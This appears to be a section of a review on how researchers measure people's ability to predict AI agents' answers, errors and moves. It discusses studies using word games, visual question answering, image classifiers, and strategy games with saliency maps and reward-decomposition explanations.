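A rating of 4.2 for "knows about places" is hard to mark as right or wrong, because no point on the scale corresponds to 35 percent bad hints. Two players with the same belief may also choose different numbers. Asking players for predictions would avoid both problems, and researchers could write prediction questions for each of the three components.

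For global behavior, researchers could show a player a game in which WordBot gave two hints and the guesser made two wrong guesses, and ask whether a different second guess would have changed the third hint. They could then run WordBot with each second guess to check the answer. For knowledge distribution, they could list target words such as "Paris" and "omelet" and ask players which ones WordBot would give a bad hint for. For local behavior, they could ask players to pick WordBot's real first hint from four candidates.

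The last question would need a baseline that uses players' own answers as the predictions, since WordBot learned from human word associations. Cases like "Paris" are more informative, because a player who assumes that WordBot thinks like a person will not expect "plant".

### What ratings and team scores leave out

Studies of similar games have mostly measured people's opinions of their partner or how well the team did. In *Human-AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Game Setting* (Ashktorab et al., 2020), 164 people played a word-association game, some believing their partner was a person and others believing it was an AI. Those who believed their partner was human found it more likeable, intelligent and creative, and felt more rapport with it. The researchers found no difference in how often the teams won or how many turns they took.

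*Effects of Communication Directionality and AI Agent Differences in Human-AI Interaction* (2021), a follow-up with 199 people, also varied the agent and whether it led or responded. This time there were differences in both the ratings and the results of the games. The bias against AI partners varied with the agent and its role. Ratings of a partner's intelligence can therefore depend on what people believe the partner is and on its role, so they are weak evidence of whether people can predict its behavior.

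GuessWhich illustrates a different problem with team scores. Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues designed the game for *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games* (2017). The player works with ALICE, an AI agent that answers questions about an image the player can't see. The player reads a short caption, asks nine questions, and after each answer picks the most likely image from a pool. At the end, the player clicks on images until they find the right one, and the score is the number of guesses.

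The researchers compared two versions of ALICE. They trained the first to imitate people's answers in conversations about images. They trained the second the same way, then further by reinforcement learning in games with a program that asked the questions. In earlier work, this extra training made teams of two programs much better at finding the image. In this study, it did not help human players, who over 560 games needed an average of 6.86 guesses with the first version and 7.19 with the second, a difference well within the margin of error. Players also rated the two versions similarly for accuracy, consistency and four other qualities.

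These results do not show whether players had learned how ALICE behaved. Chattopadhyay and colleagues use "mental model" to mean the player's idea of the hidden image. That idea depends on how good ALICE's answers are, how well the player chooses questions, and how far the player allows for ALICE's mistakes. Someone who asks poor questions but knows when to doubt the answers could get the same score as someone who asks good questions and believes every answer. The researchers noticed that one wrong answer misled the player in some games, which suggests that people did not always know when to doubt ALICE.

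The questions players asked may reveal more than the score about what they learned. Most were yes-or-no questions, and questions about color were the next most common. Chattopadhyay and colleagues offer two explanations: either such questions are the best way to tell the images apart, or players had discovered what ALICE was good at. Researchers could test the second by checking whether players shifted toward the kinds of question ALICE answered well as they played more games.

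Chattopadhyay and colleagues let each person play at most ten games, because earlier research had found that people predict an AI system's answers more accurately as they become familiar with it. Differences in players' familiarity would have distorted the comparison between two versions of ALICE. Researchers testing mental models, however, want to measure that familiarity.

### Reading beliefs from moves

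Villareale and Zhu (2021) argue in *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* that researchers can use the moves in a game as evidence of what players believe. Interviews interrupt the game, and thinking aloud misses beliefs that people are not conscious of. Play traces record what a player did and how the agent responded, providing what Villareale and Zhu call "snapshots" of a mental model at a given moment.

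In the board game Hey Robot, players try to get a smart speaker to say a particular word without saying it themselves. A player whose word is "India" might ask where the Taj Mahal is. In asking, the player makes an action prediction, that the speaker's answer will include "India", and the reply tests it immediately. As the game went on, players realized that the speaker seemed to pick up on keywords instead of understanding whole sentences, so they began to phrase their questions like web searches. For "Jurassic Park", one asked which movie Richard Attenborough had been in during the '90s.

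The change to keywords is better evidence than the Taj Mahal question that players had learned something about this particular speaker. The Taj Mahal question is like predicting "Canberra" in the quiz, because a player could ask it without any experience of the speaker. Villareale and Zhu also noticed that players who blamed themselves for a failed question tended to learn more about the speaker than those who blamed the speaker. These observations come from a single game session, so they are best treated as ideas to test.

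In a larger study, *I Want To See How Smart This AI Really Is*, Villareale, Harteveld and Zhu (2022) asked ten pairs of students to play iNNk, a drawing game in which players try to fool a neural network. One player sketches a secret word, and the other has to guess it within 30 seconds and before the network does. The network was trained on 40 million sketches covering 345 words. To win, the sketcher has to draw something that a person will recognize and the network won't, so each drawing is in effect a prediction of what the network will fail to recognize.

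One pair noticed that the network seemed to look at the overall shape of a drawing, so they tried drawing things upside down. They kept winning and concluded that it could only recognize pictures the right way up. Another pair tried the same trick, lost a round, and wondered whether the network had learned it. By the end, they believed that it was learning their strategies. This was probably wrong, because the designers had trained the network beforehand. A single loss has simpler explanations, such as the word being "donut", which was in the game and looks much the same upside down. The losing players in Passcode had also wrongly thought that WordBot had a memory.

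Villareale and colleagues studied how beliefs develop, so they did not score how accurate the beliefs were. Six pairs started mainly from what they already knew about technology, and four from what they observed in the game. Six pairs built on their earlier conclusions, while the other four tended to form new ideas from what had just happened. Having more ideas did not mean having better ones. The pair that thought the network was learning from them had 11 ideas about it, while a pair with only four became more specific about how the network interpreted drawings.

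Some of the players' beliefs can be checked against the network's training data. Two pairs correctly concluded that it had learned from drawings by people. Another pair won several rounds with simple drawings and concluded that it had learned from more photorealistic images. Their wins showed that the strategy worked, but a network can fail on a simple sketch for many reasons, so the evidence from the games fits both conclusions to some extent.

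Players' moves also may not show what they believe about the AI. A player may draw something odd just to see what happens, as the player who supplied the study's title seems to have done. A sketcher may avoid a trick that would fool the network because the human partner wouldn't recognize the drawing either. And after each match, the researchers asked pairs to stop using any strategy they thought was effective. This encouraged players to explore, but their later drawings no longer showed what they thought would work best.

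The evidence would be easier to interpret if, before each round, the sketcher estimated the chance that the network would guess the drawing within 30 seconds. Sketchers would probably give a forecast near 50 percent for an experimental drawing and a much lower one for a trick they trusted to fool the network. Researchers could then score the forecasts with the Brier score.

### Language models as partners

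More recent guessing games use language models, which can play from written instructions without special training. Researchers who use these games do not always set out to study what people believe about the AI. In *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (2025), for example, people played a code-guessing game against an opponent they knew was an AI. The researchers used the results to show that language models played worse than a group of non-expert people.

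Cazalets, Janssens and colleagues (2025), in *Human Alignment*, used a game in which choosing a move is more like predicting a partner's action. Two players try to converge on a shared word, so each has to anticipate what the other will say. The study paired people with either a language model or another person to examine how they adapted their strategies. A match between the two words is still weaker evidence of a good mental model than a correct prediction in the quiz, because the partner may also be trying to match the player.

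In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), people played 50 rounds of a picture game with either another person or GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. In each round, one partner described an abstract figure and the other had to pick it out. Over many rounds, partners can settle on a convention, such as a short name for a figure. According to the paper's full title, people and language models both learn to do this, "just not with each other".

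Participants did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI. At the end, they said which they thought it was, how confident they were from 0 to 100, and why. Each guess is either right or wrong, so the confidence ratings can be used to check calibration. But the question tests whether people can recognize what kind of partner they have. Someone could recognize GPT-5 from its style without being able to predict how it would describe the next figure. Asking "What will your partner call this figure next time?" would test that ability directly.

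The researchers also had copies of GPT-5 play each other. If two copies can form conventions, each must be using what happened in earlier rounds. A player would then be right to assume that GPT-5 remembers those rounds, though the same assumption was wrong about WordBot, which never used them.

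## Can people foresee a model's answers and errors after practice?

Players in a guessing game have to anticipate their partner, but researchers rarely ask them to say what they expect it to do. *It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues, 2017) let people practice with an AI system that answers questions about images, then tested how well they could predict its answers and its mistakes. A second paper on visual question answering (VQA), *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018), tested explanations in more ways.

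### An agent with regular mistakes

The researchers called the agent Vicki. It was a neural network from 2016 that took an image and a question and picked one of 1,000 answers. It answered 62.2 percent of questions correctly on a standard test, the best result for a model at the time, while people answered 83.3 percent correctly.

Vicki's mistakes followed patterns. When asked the color of a small object, such as a soda can, it might name the main color of the whole picture. About half the time, its answer seemed fixed after only half the question. It often answered "2" to "How many" questions and "white" to "What color" questions, whatever the picture showed. It also could not reply that a question made no sense. It gave the color of the grass as "blue" in pictures without any grass, and when asked what a sign said, it answered "banana" for pictures in which bananas stood out.

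Vicki always gave the same answer to the same question about the same image, so a perfect prediction score was possible in principle.

The studies used two tasks. In failure prediction, a version of failure forecasting, a person sees an image and a question and says whether Vicki will answer correctly. The person does not see Vicki's answer, because otherwise they could check it against the picture. In knowledge prediction, a version of action prediction, the person tries to pick Vicki's exact answer from a menu of all 1,000 possible answers.

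The researchers first tested people without any practice. They told 88 people only that Vicki was an AI trained to answer questions about images. These people predicted that Vicki would be right 75 percent of the time, but it was right on only 61.5 percent of the questions. They often expected it to get counting questions right, though it was bad at them. Their predictions were correct 59.9 percent of the time, slightly less than if they had always said "right". With failures and successes weighted equally, they scored 54.2 percent, against 50 percent for always saying "right", so they could foresee Vicki's failures only slightly. In knowledge prediction, another 173 people named Vicki's exact answer 24.8 percent of the time, while always choosing "yes" would have scored 15.8 percent.

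### Fifty cases of practice

The main study simplified the task by giving each worker one of seven questions, such as "Is it raining?", "What time is it?" or "What color is the umbrella?", paired with 100 different images. The first 50 images were for practice and the other 50 were the test. During practice, some workers saw a running score and learned after each prediction whether Vicki had been right or, in knowledge prediction, what it had answered. Other workers saw the same images without feedback. Nobody got feedback during the test.

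The 280 participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each took part in only one condition, because experience with Vicki would have carried over into another. In failure prediction, the question always applied to the image. In knowledge prediction, the researchers paired questions with random images, and earlier research suggests that the question doesn't apply to the image in about 79 percent of such pairs. For example, a worker might have to predict Vicki's answer to a question about an umbrella when the picture didn't contain one.

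| Share of correct predictions in the test | Failure prediction | Knowledge prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Always "right", or always Vicki's commonest answer ("no") | 58.29% | 13.4% |
| Vicki's commonest answer to each question | does not apply | 31.43% |
| Workers without feedback | 62.66% | 21.27% |
| Workers with feedback | 75.75% | 51.11% |

The knowledge prediction result is strong evidence that workers with feedback learned something about how Vicki's answers depend on the picture. A worker who had learned only Vicki's usual answer to each question, such as "no" to "Is it raining?", would have scored about 31 percent. Workers with feedback scored almost 20 points higher.

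The failure prediction result is harder to interpret because always predicting that Vicki is right is a weak baseline for people who have practiced on one question. For example, Vicki's success rates on the seven questions could be 90, 80, 70, 60, 50, 35 and 23 percent, which average 58.29 percent. Workers who learned only whether Vicki usually got their question right, and predicted that every time, would then score about 70 percent on average. Chandrasekaran and colleagues give a baseline for each question in knowledge prediction but not in failure prediction, so it is unclear how much of the 13-point gain reflects knowledge of which images Vicki would get wrong.

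The groups were also small. The 2017 study had two workers per condition for each question, so at most 14 people produced each percentage in the last two rows of the table. Workers without feedback beat the "always right" baseline by 4.4 points. If their roughly 700 test predictions were all independent, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 3.6 points. But each worker made 50 predictions, so the real margin is probably wider, and the lead may be due to chance. The gains from feedback are much larger.

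### Why feedback helped more with exact answers

Feedback improved failure prediction by 13.09 points and knowledge prediction by 29.84 points. Chandrasekaran and colleagues attribute the difference to how hard knowledge prediction is for a newcomer, who must choose from 1,000 answers and often has to predict the model's reply to a question that doesn't fit the picture.

People also learn more from feedback in knowledge prediction, because they see Vicki's answer and not only whether it was wrong. If Vicki gets a question about an umbrella wrong, for example, seeing that it answered "pink" about a picture full of pink flowers suggests a rule. Workers given the question "What time is it?" learned that Vicki tended to give answers like "daytime" instead of a time on the clock. One worker thought that it chose noon or morning whenever there was food in the picture.

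Some of this learning was about vocabulary. One worker complained about having to choose between different ways of saying day and night, and another noticed that the menu included "bus stop" but not "bus station". Knowing which words Vicki uses is part of knowing the agent, but it doesn't help people much in deciding when to trust Vicki.

The two groups gained about equally when measured by how much of the gap to a perfect score feedback closed. Without feedback, workers in failure prediction were 37 points short of a perfect score, and feedback closed about 35 percent of that gap. In knowledge prediction, the gap was 79 points, and feedback closed about 38 percent. So the larger gain in points also doesn't mean that practice worked better for exact answers.

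The form of practice also affected test scores. In one version of knowledge prediction, workers practiced on groups of 4 to 16 images for which Vicki had given the same answer, and had to guess that answer. They were right 68.7 percent of the time in practice, compared with 49.3 percent for workers who saw one image at a time. But when tested on single images, they scored only 41.6 percent, compared with 51.1 percent for the workers who had practiced on single images. The researchers suspect that looking for what a group of images had in common kept people from learning what mattered in each one.

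### Explanations made no measurable difference

Chandrasekaran and colleagues also tested three kinds of explanation. The first was a bar chart of Vicki's confidence in its five most likely answers, without the answers themselves. The second was an attention map, which highlights the image regions and question words that the network weighted most heavily. The third was a heat map, made with a method called Grad-CAM, of the image regions that contributed most to the network's top answer.

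None of the explanations made a statistically significant difference in either task, whether workers saw them throughout, only during practice, or only in the test without having had any feedback. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there. One worker wrote that the model, Vicki, could look at the right spot and still guess wrong.

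With so few workers in each condition, the study could have missed a modest benefit, but a later study of a different program found no benefit either. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, had 200 people predict whether a program would label short reviews as positive or negative. Some saw how much each word had influenced earlier labels, either as a heat map or as a bar chart. Neither format significantly changed how well people predicted the labels, although people who saw heat maps felt the program was more predictable than those who saw bar charts did.

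Explanations can make people worse at predicting a model's errors. In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (2020), people tried to guess which wrong label an image classifier had given a picture. In the second of the paper's two experiments, they were right 73 percent of the time without visual explanations and 63 percent of the time with them.

### Programs that predict Vicki's failures

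For comparison, Chandrasekaran and colleagues built several programs that did the failure prediction task. Always predicting success would score 58.29 percent.

| What the program used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Vicki's confidence in its top answer | 60% |
| How evenly Vicki's confidence was spread over its answers | 60% |
| Vicki's confidence in its top five answers | 61.43% |
| The question and the image | 65% |
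| The question and the Grad-CAM heat map | 73.14% |
| Vicki's confidence in all 1,000 answers | 81% |

These results suggest why the bar chart didn't help people. It showed Vicki's confidence in its top five answers, and even a neural network trained on about 81,000 examples could do little with those five numbers. The heat maps did hold some information about Vicki's failures, since a program that combined them with the question scored 73 percent, but workers evidently didn't manage to use it after 50 cases.

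Chandrasekaran and colleagues warn against using these figures to compare people with machines, because the programs learned from many kinds of question, while each worker practiced only on the kind in the test. The figures show, however, that Vicki's full output contained much more information about its errors than people received. The researchers suggest that the best program's score might be a useful explanation to give people, since it directly estimates how likely Vicki is to fail.

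### Showing people similar images

Another kind of help is to show people other cases that the agent treats as similar. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Won't you see my neighbor?* with an image classifier that decided whether a picture was about baseball. A neural network in the classifier turned each picture into a list of 4,096 numbers. The researchers reduced each list to two numbers, used them to place the picture on a map, and took the four closest pictures as its neighbors.

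Each of the study's 149 participants saw three blocks of 20 pictures. For each picture, they said whether they thought it was about baseball, predicted what the classifier would say, and rated their confidence in the prediction. They then saw the classifier's answer. In the last two blocks, one group also saw the four neighbors below each picture.

The classifier was more than 90 percent accurate overall, but the researchers chose the pictures so that it was right on exactly 14 of the 20 in each block. Someone who always expected it to be right would therefore score 14.

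| Average correct predictions, out of 20 | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 12.0 | 13.4 | 12.8 |
| Neighbors added in blocks 2 and 3 | 12.3 | 13.9 | 14.3 |

By the last block, the group with neighbors was 1.5 pictures ahead, a difference very unlikely to be chance. But their score was only just above 14, and the other group never reached 14. People in the other group classified about 98 percent of the pictures correctly themselves, so they would have scored about 13.8 by predicting that the classifier would always agree with them. Instead, they tried to guess where it would go wrong and lost more points than they gained.

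These people may still have known something about the error boundary. Balanced accuracy or d′ would have shown this better than the number of correct predictions. Glasgow and colleagues, from the same group, report that people did not learn to predict a classifier's performance over several trials in an earlier study that did not use neighbors.

The neighbors seem to have helped because people followed them. Predictions improved most for pictures whose neighbors mostly belonged to the class the classifier chose, and got worse for pictures where few did. People who saw neighbors were right more often than people who didn't, but were slightly less confident in their predictions.

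Seeing the neighbors also made people worse at classifying the pictures themselves. This group classified 98.9 percent of the pictures correctly in the first block, before the neighbors appeared, but only 92.4 and 93.4 percent in the next two blocks. The other group stayed at about 98 percent. For one picture, only 56 percent of the people who saw neighbors gave the correct class, compared with 99 percent of those who didn't. Glasgow and colleagues suggest that people had started to see the pictures as the classifier did. Some people may also have mixed up the two questions, which came one after the other, or four baseball pictures may have made them more willing to call a fifth one "about baseball in some way".

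People with neighbors predicted about 1.5 more of the classifier's last 20 answers correctly than the other group did, but they also misclassified about one more picture themselves. Whatever the cause, this loss of accuracy matters when a person's job is to check the agent's answers, because checking requires their own judgment.

The written comments suggest that people who predicted well had revised their ideas. One had expected the classifier to rely on bats and gloves but came to think the field and the players' uniforms mattered more. A participant who did poorly wrote, "The only thing that changed over the course of the experiment was my confusion."

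### What practice on one question can show

The Vicki workers who got feedback saw 50 answers to a question, then took a test that used the same question with new images. Their scores show that people can learn how an agent responds to one question and apply this to new images, but not whether the workers learned anything about Vicki that would help with other questions. Someone who has learned that Vicki nearly always answers "no" to "Is it raining?" may have no idea how it will answer a question about the color of a car.

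Ordinary users ask many different questions, so 50 cases might include only one or two of each kind. They would probably learn more slowly than the Vicki workers did, although they might notice habits across questions, such as naming the main color in the picture. To test this directly, researchers could train people on some questions and test them on others. If they scored no better on the new questions than people without feedback, their mental models were specific to the questions they had practiced. Researchers could also repeat the test a week later, since people forget the details of a system.

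Some anecdotal evidence suggests that broader knowledge of an agent is useful. The researchers gave a shorter version of failure prediction, without feedback, to a specialist in visual question answering and to another researcher who worked on computer vision more generally. The specialist was right 80 percent of the time and the other researcher 60 percent. Two people are too few to prove much, but the specialist presumably knew the habits of this kind of agent and didn't need to practice on a particular question.

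*A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (Alipour, Schulze and colleagues, 2020) came closer to ordinary use by mixing questions. Its 90 participants predicted whether a network similar to Vicki would be right, and after each prediction saw the correct answer and the network's top five answers. One group of 15 never saw explanations. The other five groups saw them in alternate blocks of trials, in forms including heat maps, object outlines and short texts. Unlike the Vicki workers, these five groups benefited from the explanations. They predicted significantly better than the group without explanations when the network was wrong, but not when it was right.

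People who saw explanations may have done better partly because they spent more time on each case. All participants had up to an hour, and the group without explanations completed about 275 cases each, while the group that saw every kind of explanation completed about 56. The statistical test also seems to have treated every trial as independent, although each person contributed dozens or hundreds, so the differences may be less certain than they look. When the network was wrong, people who found an explanation more helpful tended to make worse predictions.

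A general sense of what an agent is good at would carry over from one question to the next. Alipour, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA*, asked people to rank the abilities of a question-answering agent, and found that some explanations brought these rankings closer to its real performance. In contrast, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Competence*, found that explanations didn't help people notice that a system couldn't see color. They secretly gave several question-answering systems gray versions of color pictures, while 160 people saw the originals and rated what the systems could do. Explanations generally made the systems seem more competent, regardless of how well they performed. But participants saw answers from several systems in mixed order, so they had little chance to get to know any one of them.

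### Newer agents

Vicki is now a very old system, and a test of a current agent would have to work differently. Language models write their answers freely instead of choosing from a list of 1,000, so researchers would need a rule for when a prediction matches. Current models also fail less often. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) tested 33 models that answer questions about images. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, averaged 87 percent correct across 11 kinds of task. Someone who always predicted that it would succeed would score far better than the Vicki workers did after practice.

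Newer kinds of explanations may help people recognize a model's errors, at least after it has answered. In *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026), 17 people tried to answer questions about documents using only a model's visual explanations. They found the correct answer 88 percent of the time when the model was right, but only 15 percent of the time when it was wrong. An explanation that doesn't lead a person to an answer may be a useful warning. But the study was small and tested whether people can judge an answer from its explanation, not whether they can predict a failure in advance.

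Practice with one agent might also help people predict another. Chandrasekaran and colleagues mention informal studies in which people's skill at predicting one question-answering model carried over to a second. Kim and Moon's results make this plausible. For each open model, they used the average accuracy of the others to guess which of two kinds of task it would do worse on. The guesses were right in 94 percent of cases, giving more weight to pairs that differed more in difficulty. A person who knows what is generally hard for such models could therefore predict many of a new model's weaknesses.

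The same method works less well for some of the commercial models. It was right in only 70 percent of cases for Claude Haiku 5.5, from the AI company Anthropic. In counting tasks, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed far above that of other models as the number of objects in a picture grew. Someone who had learned from Vicki that agents of this kind can't count would expect these two to fail in many cases where they succeed.

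## Can people predict the next move of an agent in play?

Vicki's answer to one question did not affect the next question. An agent that plays a game changes its situation with every move, which makes its behavior harder to predict and the predictions harder to score.

A person who predicts five moves ahead and is right about each one 80 percent of the time will get all five right only about one time in three, even if the mistakes are independent. In practice, one mistake often leads to another, because after a wrong prediction the person is predicting from a situation that never arises.

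In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025), participants watched a character's first 20 steps in a gridworld, a simple game in which characters move between squares and carry colored blocks, and then predicted its next five actions. A person controlled the character in one study, and a short program did in another. The predictions served mainly as a benchmark for the researchers' own prediction software, which did about as well as people on average. People were much better than the software at anticipating someone who patrolled the grid clockwise or moved all the pink blocks to a corner. The software did better with mechanical rules, such as moving up if possible and otherwise down, possibly because people look for a purpose behind the moves, which doesn't help with an agent acting out of habit.

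Many moves are also obvious to any competent player. If a chess program can capture an undefended queen, most chess players will predict that it will, even if they have never seen it play. The own-answer baseline can therefore be high in a game, as it is for a quiz player who knows the capitals.

Another difficulty is that an AI partner's next move depends partly on what the person does. The best-known study of next-move prediction avoids this by having people watch the agent instead of playing with it.

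### A strategy game with 14 decisions

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, wanted every participant to consider the same decisions. This is hard in a commercial strategy game. People watching a match notice different things, and a StarCraft II player has, by one estimate, about 10²⁶ possible actions at any moment. So the researchers built a game with only four possible actions.

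The agent controls a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants, and must attack the object in one of them. The object may be a fort, a town, a city or an enemy tank, and the forts, towns and cities may be friendly. The agent gains points for damaging or destroying enemies, and loses points when it or a friendly object takes damage. After destroying something, it moves to a new map with its remaining health. It learned to play by reinforcement learning over 30,000 games. After training, it always chose the action it rated highest, so its moves, like Vicki's answers, did not vary at random.

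The participants were 124 people at Oregon State University. None of them studied computer science or had taken a course in AI, though 78 percent had spent at least ten hours playing real-time strategy games. After a 20-minute tutorial, they went through 14 of the agent's decisions. Each time, they saw the map, clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack, and wrote down why. They then saw what the agent did, along with an explanation if their group received one. At the end, as a second test of their understanding, they described in their own words how the agent made its decisions.

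### Saliency maps and reward bars

One group saw only the game and the score. The second group also saw saliency maps, the third saw reward bars, and the fourth saw both.

A saliency map highlights the parts of an agent's input that most affect its output. To make one, Anderson and colleagues altered one object at a time and measured how much this changed the agent's estimate of its future points. They might turn a friendly fort into an enemy one, remove a tank, or change an object's health by 30 percent. The more the estimate changed, the brighter the object appeared. They made separate maps for an object's health, its size, whether it was a friend or an enemy, whether it was a city or a fort, and whether it was a tank. They told participants that the maps were "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall".

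Reward bars come from a technique called reward decomposition. An agent of this kind estimates, for each action it could take, the total reward it can expect from then on. That single number shows which action the agent prefers but not why. Reward decomposition splits the reward into types and has the agent estimate each one separately. The estimates then add up to the total:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

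Here s is the situation, a is an action, and c is a type of reward, so Q_c(s, a) is the future reward of type c that the agent expects after taking action a. The agent takes the action with the largest total across all reward types. This agent had six types of reward, covering damage to and destruction of enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities. Each action had one bar per reward type.

The following example, with made-up numbers and three of the six types, shows what a participant could learn from the bars.

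| Points the agent expects from | Attack the large fort | Attack the small fort |
|---|---|---|
| Damaging enemy forts | +60 | +40 |
| Destroying enemy forts | +90 | +80 |
| Damage to friendly forts | −70 | −20 |
| Total | 80 | 100 |

The agent attacks the small fort. The bars show that it chose this target because of the expected damage to its friends. Someone who saw only the move might think instead that the agent prefers easy targets.

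### Better descriptions without better predictions

The researchers scored participants' descriptions against four facts about the agent: it behaved consistently, tried to maximize its score, attacked enemies and not friends, and preferred large, healthy targets. Each fact was worth 25 percent, with small additions for finer points and small deductions for errors. People who had seen both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher than people who had seen neither (p = .005). This difference would remain significant after a strict correction for all six pairwise comparisons among the four groups.

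The test may still overstate how much the explanations help people understand the agent. Someone who has just looked at 14 sets of bars showing expected points is likely to write that the agent adds up points, and the rubric gives credit for this. Of the 46 people who mentioned that the agent maximized its score, 36 had seen the bars. Those 36 had learned something true about the agent, but partly by reading it off the screen.

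The reward bars also revealed a flaw that was hard to discover any other way. During training, the agent sometimes made random moves, including attacks on its own side, and its learning method counted the resulting penalties in its estimates. After training, it attacked friends only when it had no other choice, but it still expected heavy penalties for doing so. Eight participants noticed this, and all eight had seen reward bars. The evidence that saliency maps gave a particular benefit is weaker. Of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen the maps, compared with about half of all participants.

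No group's predictions improved over the 14 decisions, although everyone saw the agent's real move after each prediction. The Vicki workers improved a great deal with feedback, but they had 50 cases of a single question, while these participants faced 14 different situations. Learning was also hard to detect because each decision came up once and everyone saw the decisions in the same order, so a difficult decision late in the sequence could hide an improvement. Giving people the decisions in different orders would have separated learning from difficulty, but in a game where each move leads to the next, this would require separate positions instead of a continuous match.

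Accuracy depended mostly on the decision. On four of the 14 decisions, at least 75 percent of the people without explanations were right. In one of these, the agent had only one enemy to attack, and nearly everyone predicted the move. On four others, every group scored 25 percent or less, no better than picking a quadrant at random.

Two of these four moves involved a group of similar enemies, where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest. In one case, everybody in the reward-bar group was wrong. If 30 people guessed at random among four options, the chance that all of them would be wrong is less than one in 5,000, so these people were not guessing. They shared a reasonable but mistaken expectation, for example that the agent would finish off the fort with the least health.

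In the other two, an enemy tank was threatening a friend, and most people expected the agent to deal with it, but it attacked something else. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the longer journal version of the study, reports that the agent ignored enemy tanks unless a tank was the only enemy on the map. This may be because none of its six types of reward refers to tanks. People who had seen reward bars did better than the others on all three decisions involving tanks. One of them wrote that destroying a base would earn more points than destroying a tank.

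Scores at or below chance show what people assumed about the agent when they lacked better information. Asked why they expected a move, some participants wrote what they would do themselves, such as "I'll attack the enemy, not my ally". In Anderson and colleagues' tank game, this approach works only when the agent plays as a sensible person would. The 25 percent chance level is a weak baseline on the easy decisions, because someone who expects the agent to attack enemies, and sees two enemies and two friends, already has a 50 percent chance of being right. Unless participants' predictions are compared with the moves they would make themselves, it is unclear how much they had learned about this agent in particular.

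Because results varied between decisions, an average over all 14 would also reveal little about the participants. The same people with the same beliefs would have had a different average if the mix of easy and counter-intuitive moves had been different. Anderson and colleagues examined each decision separately because, they note, combining the situations would have canceled out the effects of the explanations.

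### When more explanation made predictions worse

On three decisions, the group with both explanations predicted least accurately, and the group with no explanation predicted most accurately. Anderson and colleagues attribute this to overload. The screen could show 24 reward bars, each with its own set of saliency maps, and some people tried to consider everything they had seen. One complained that it was "confusing all around" to find the main factor behind a move.

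The timing supports this interpretation. People with both explanations took longer than the group without explanations, and at every decision their extra time was more than the saliency group's and the reward-bar group's extra time added together. They also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. On a standard workload questionnaire, people who had seen reward bars reported significantly more mental demand than people who had seen only saliency maps. The comparison is imperfect because the group with both explanations could look at up to four rows of saliency maps, while the saliency group had only one.

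Overload may not be the full explanation, however. On one of the three decisions, the agent attacked the enemy with the least health. A participant without explanations predicted this correctly "because it is the lowest health of all of the enemy objects". But according to the researchers' reference account, the agent generally prefers enemies with *more* health. A participant who had seen both explanations wrote this and predicted the wrong target, because the rule didn't fit this case. Only the written reasons show that the participant who predicted correctly had the worse general rule.

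The reasons people gave also show that explanations changed what they paid attention to. Many people who had seen reward bars predicted the agent's move by imagining the next set of bars. Doing this can be a useful way to simulate the agent, but it may lead people to overlook the map. The group that saw only reward bars referred to the current state of the game significantly less often than the other groups. The journal version concludes that it is unclear whether the bars helped people predict the agent, even though they helped people describe it.

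### Pac-Man at a junction

Anderson and colleagues showed people each explanation after they had made their prediction. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, showed explanations before the prediction to see whether they would help people predict the agent's next move. The agent had learned to play Ms. Pac-Man, in which the player moves through a maze, eating dots and avoiding ghosts.

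The 40 participants watched short clips that stopped just before the agent had to choose a direction. Half then saw three screenshots from the end of the clip. The other half saw saliency maps of the same three frames, in which the shading of each object showed whether that object raised or lowered the agent's expected reward. Everyone predicted which way Pac-Man would go and circled the objects they thought had influenced the choice. They did this for two practice clips and then ten test clips.

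The saliency group was right 58.0 percent of the time and the screenshot group 56.5 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both figures are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report how often guessing would be right. Participants chose only among the directions that walls didn't block. Guessing would be right 33 percent of the time if three directions were open, but 50 percent if only two were, and people would have done only slightly better than that.

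Results again varied widely from clip to clip. In one, Pac-Man could turn left toward a cherry or keep going down toward dots. Of the people with screenshots, 75 percent wrongly predicted that it would go for the cherry, and nearly all of them mentioned the cherry in their explanations. Of those with saliency maps, 60 percent correctly predicted that it would continue down, because the maps emphasized the dots. The saliency group also did better on one other clip, and the screenshot group did better on a third.

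People's predictions about the cherry, for example, came from their own idea of the game. They know that cherries are worth having and assume that the agent wants them too. The saliency maps corrected this assumption, but perhaps by revealing part of the answer, since the researchers computed them from the agent's estimate for its preferred action. People who could pick out the right direction from a map might not have learned anything that would help them at the next junction.

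The maps also left out walls and made objects hard to identify, so the saliency group lacked information that the screenshot group had. Iyer and colleagues suspect that participants needed more training with the maps, and that testing them as a group, with a projector and paper answer sheets, hurt their performance. With 20 people in each condition and ten clips, the study could detect only a large overall benefit.

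### How wrong is a wrong move?

In both of these games there were at most four possible moves. With more moves to choose from, people will rarely name the exact one, and a score of right or wrong doesn't show how close they came. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) shows that this is a serious problem even on a small board. The study used a version of tic-tac-toe with 36 squares, in which the winner is the first to get four in a row. After watching an agent play three games, 86 people predicted four of its moves.

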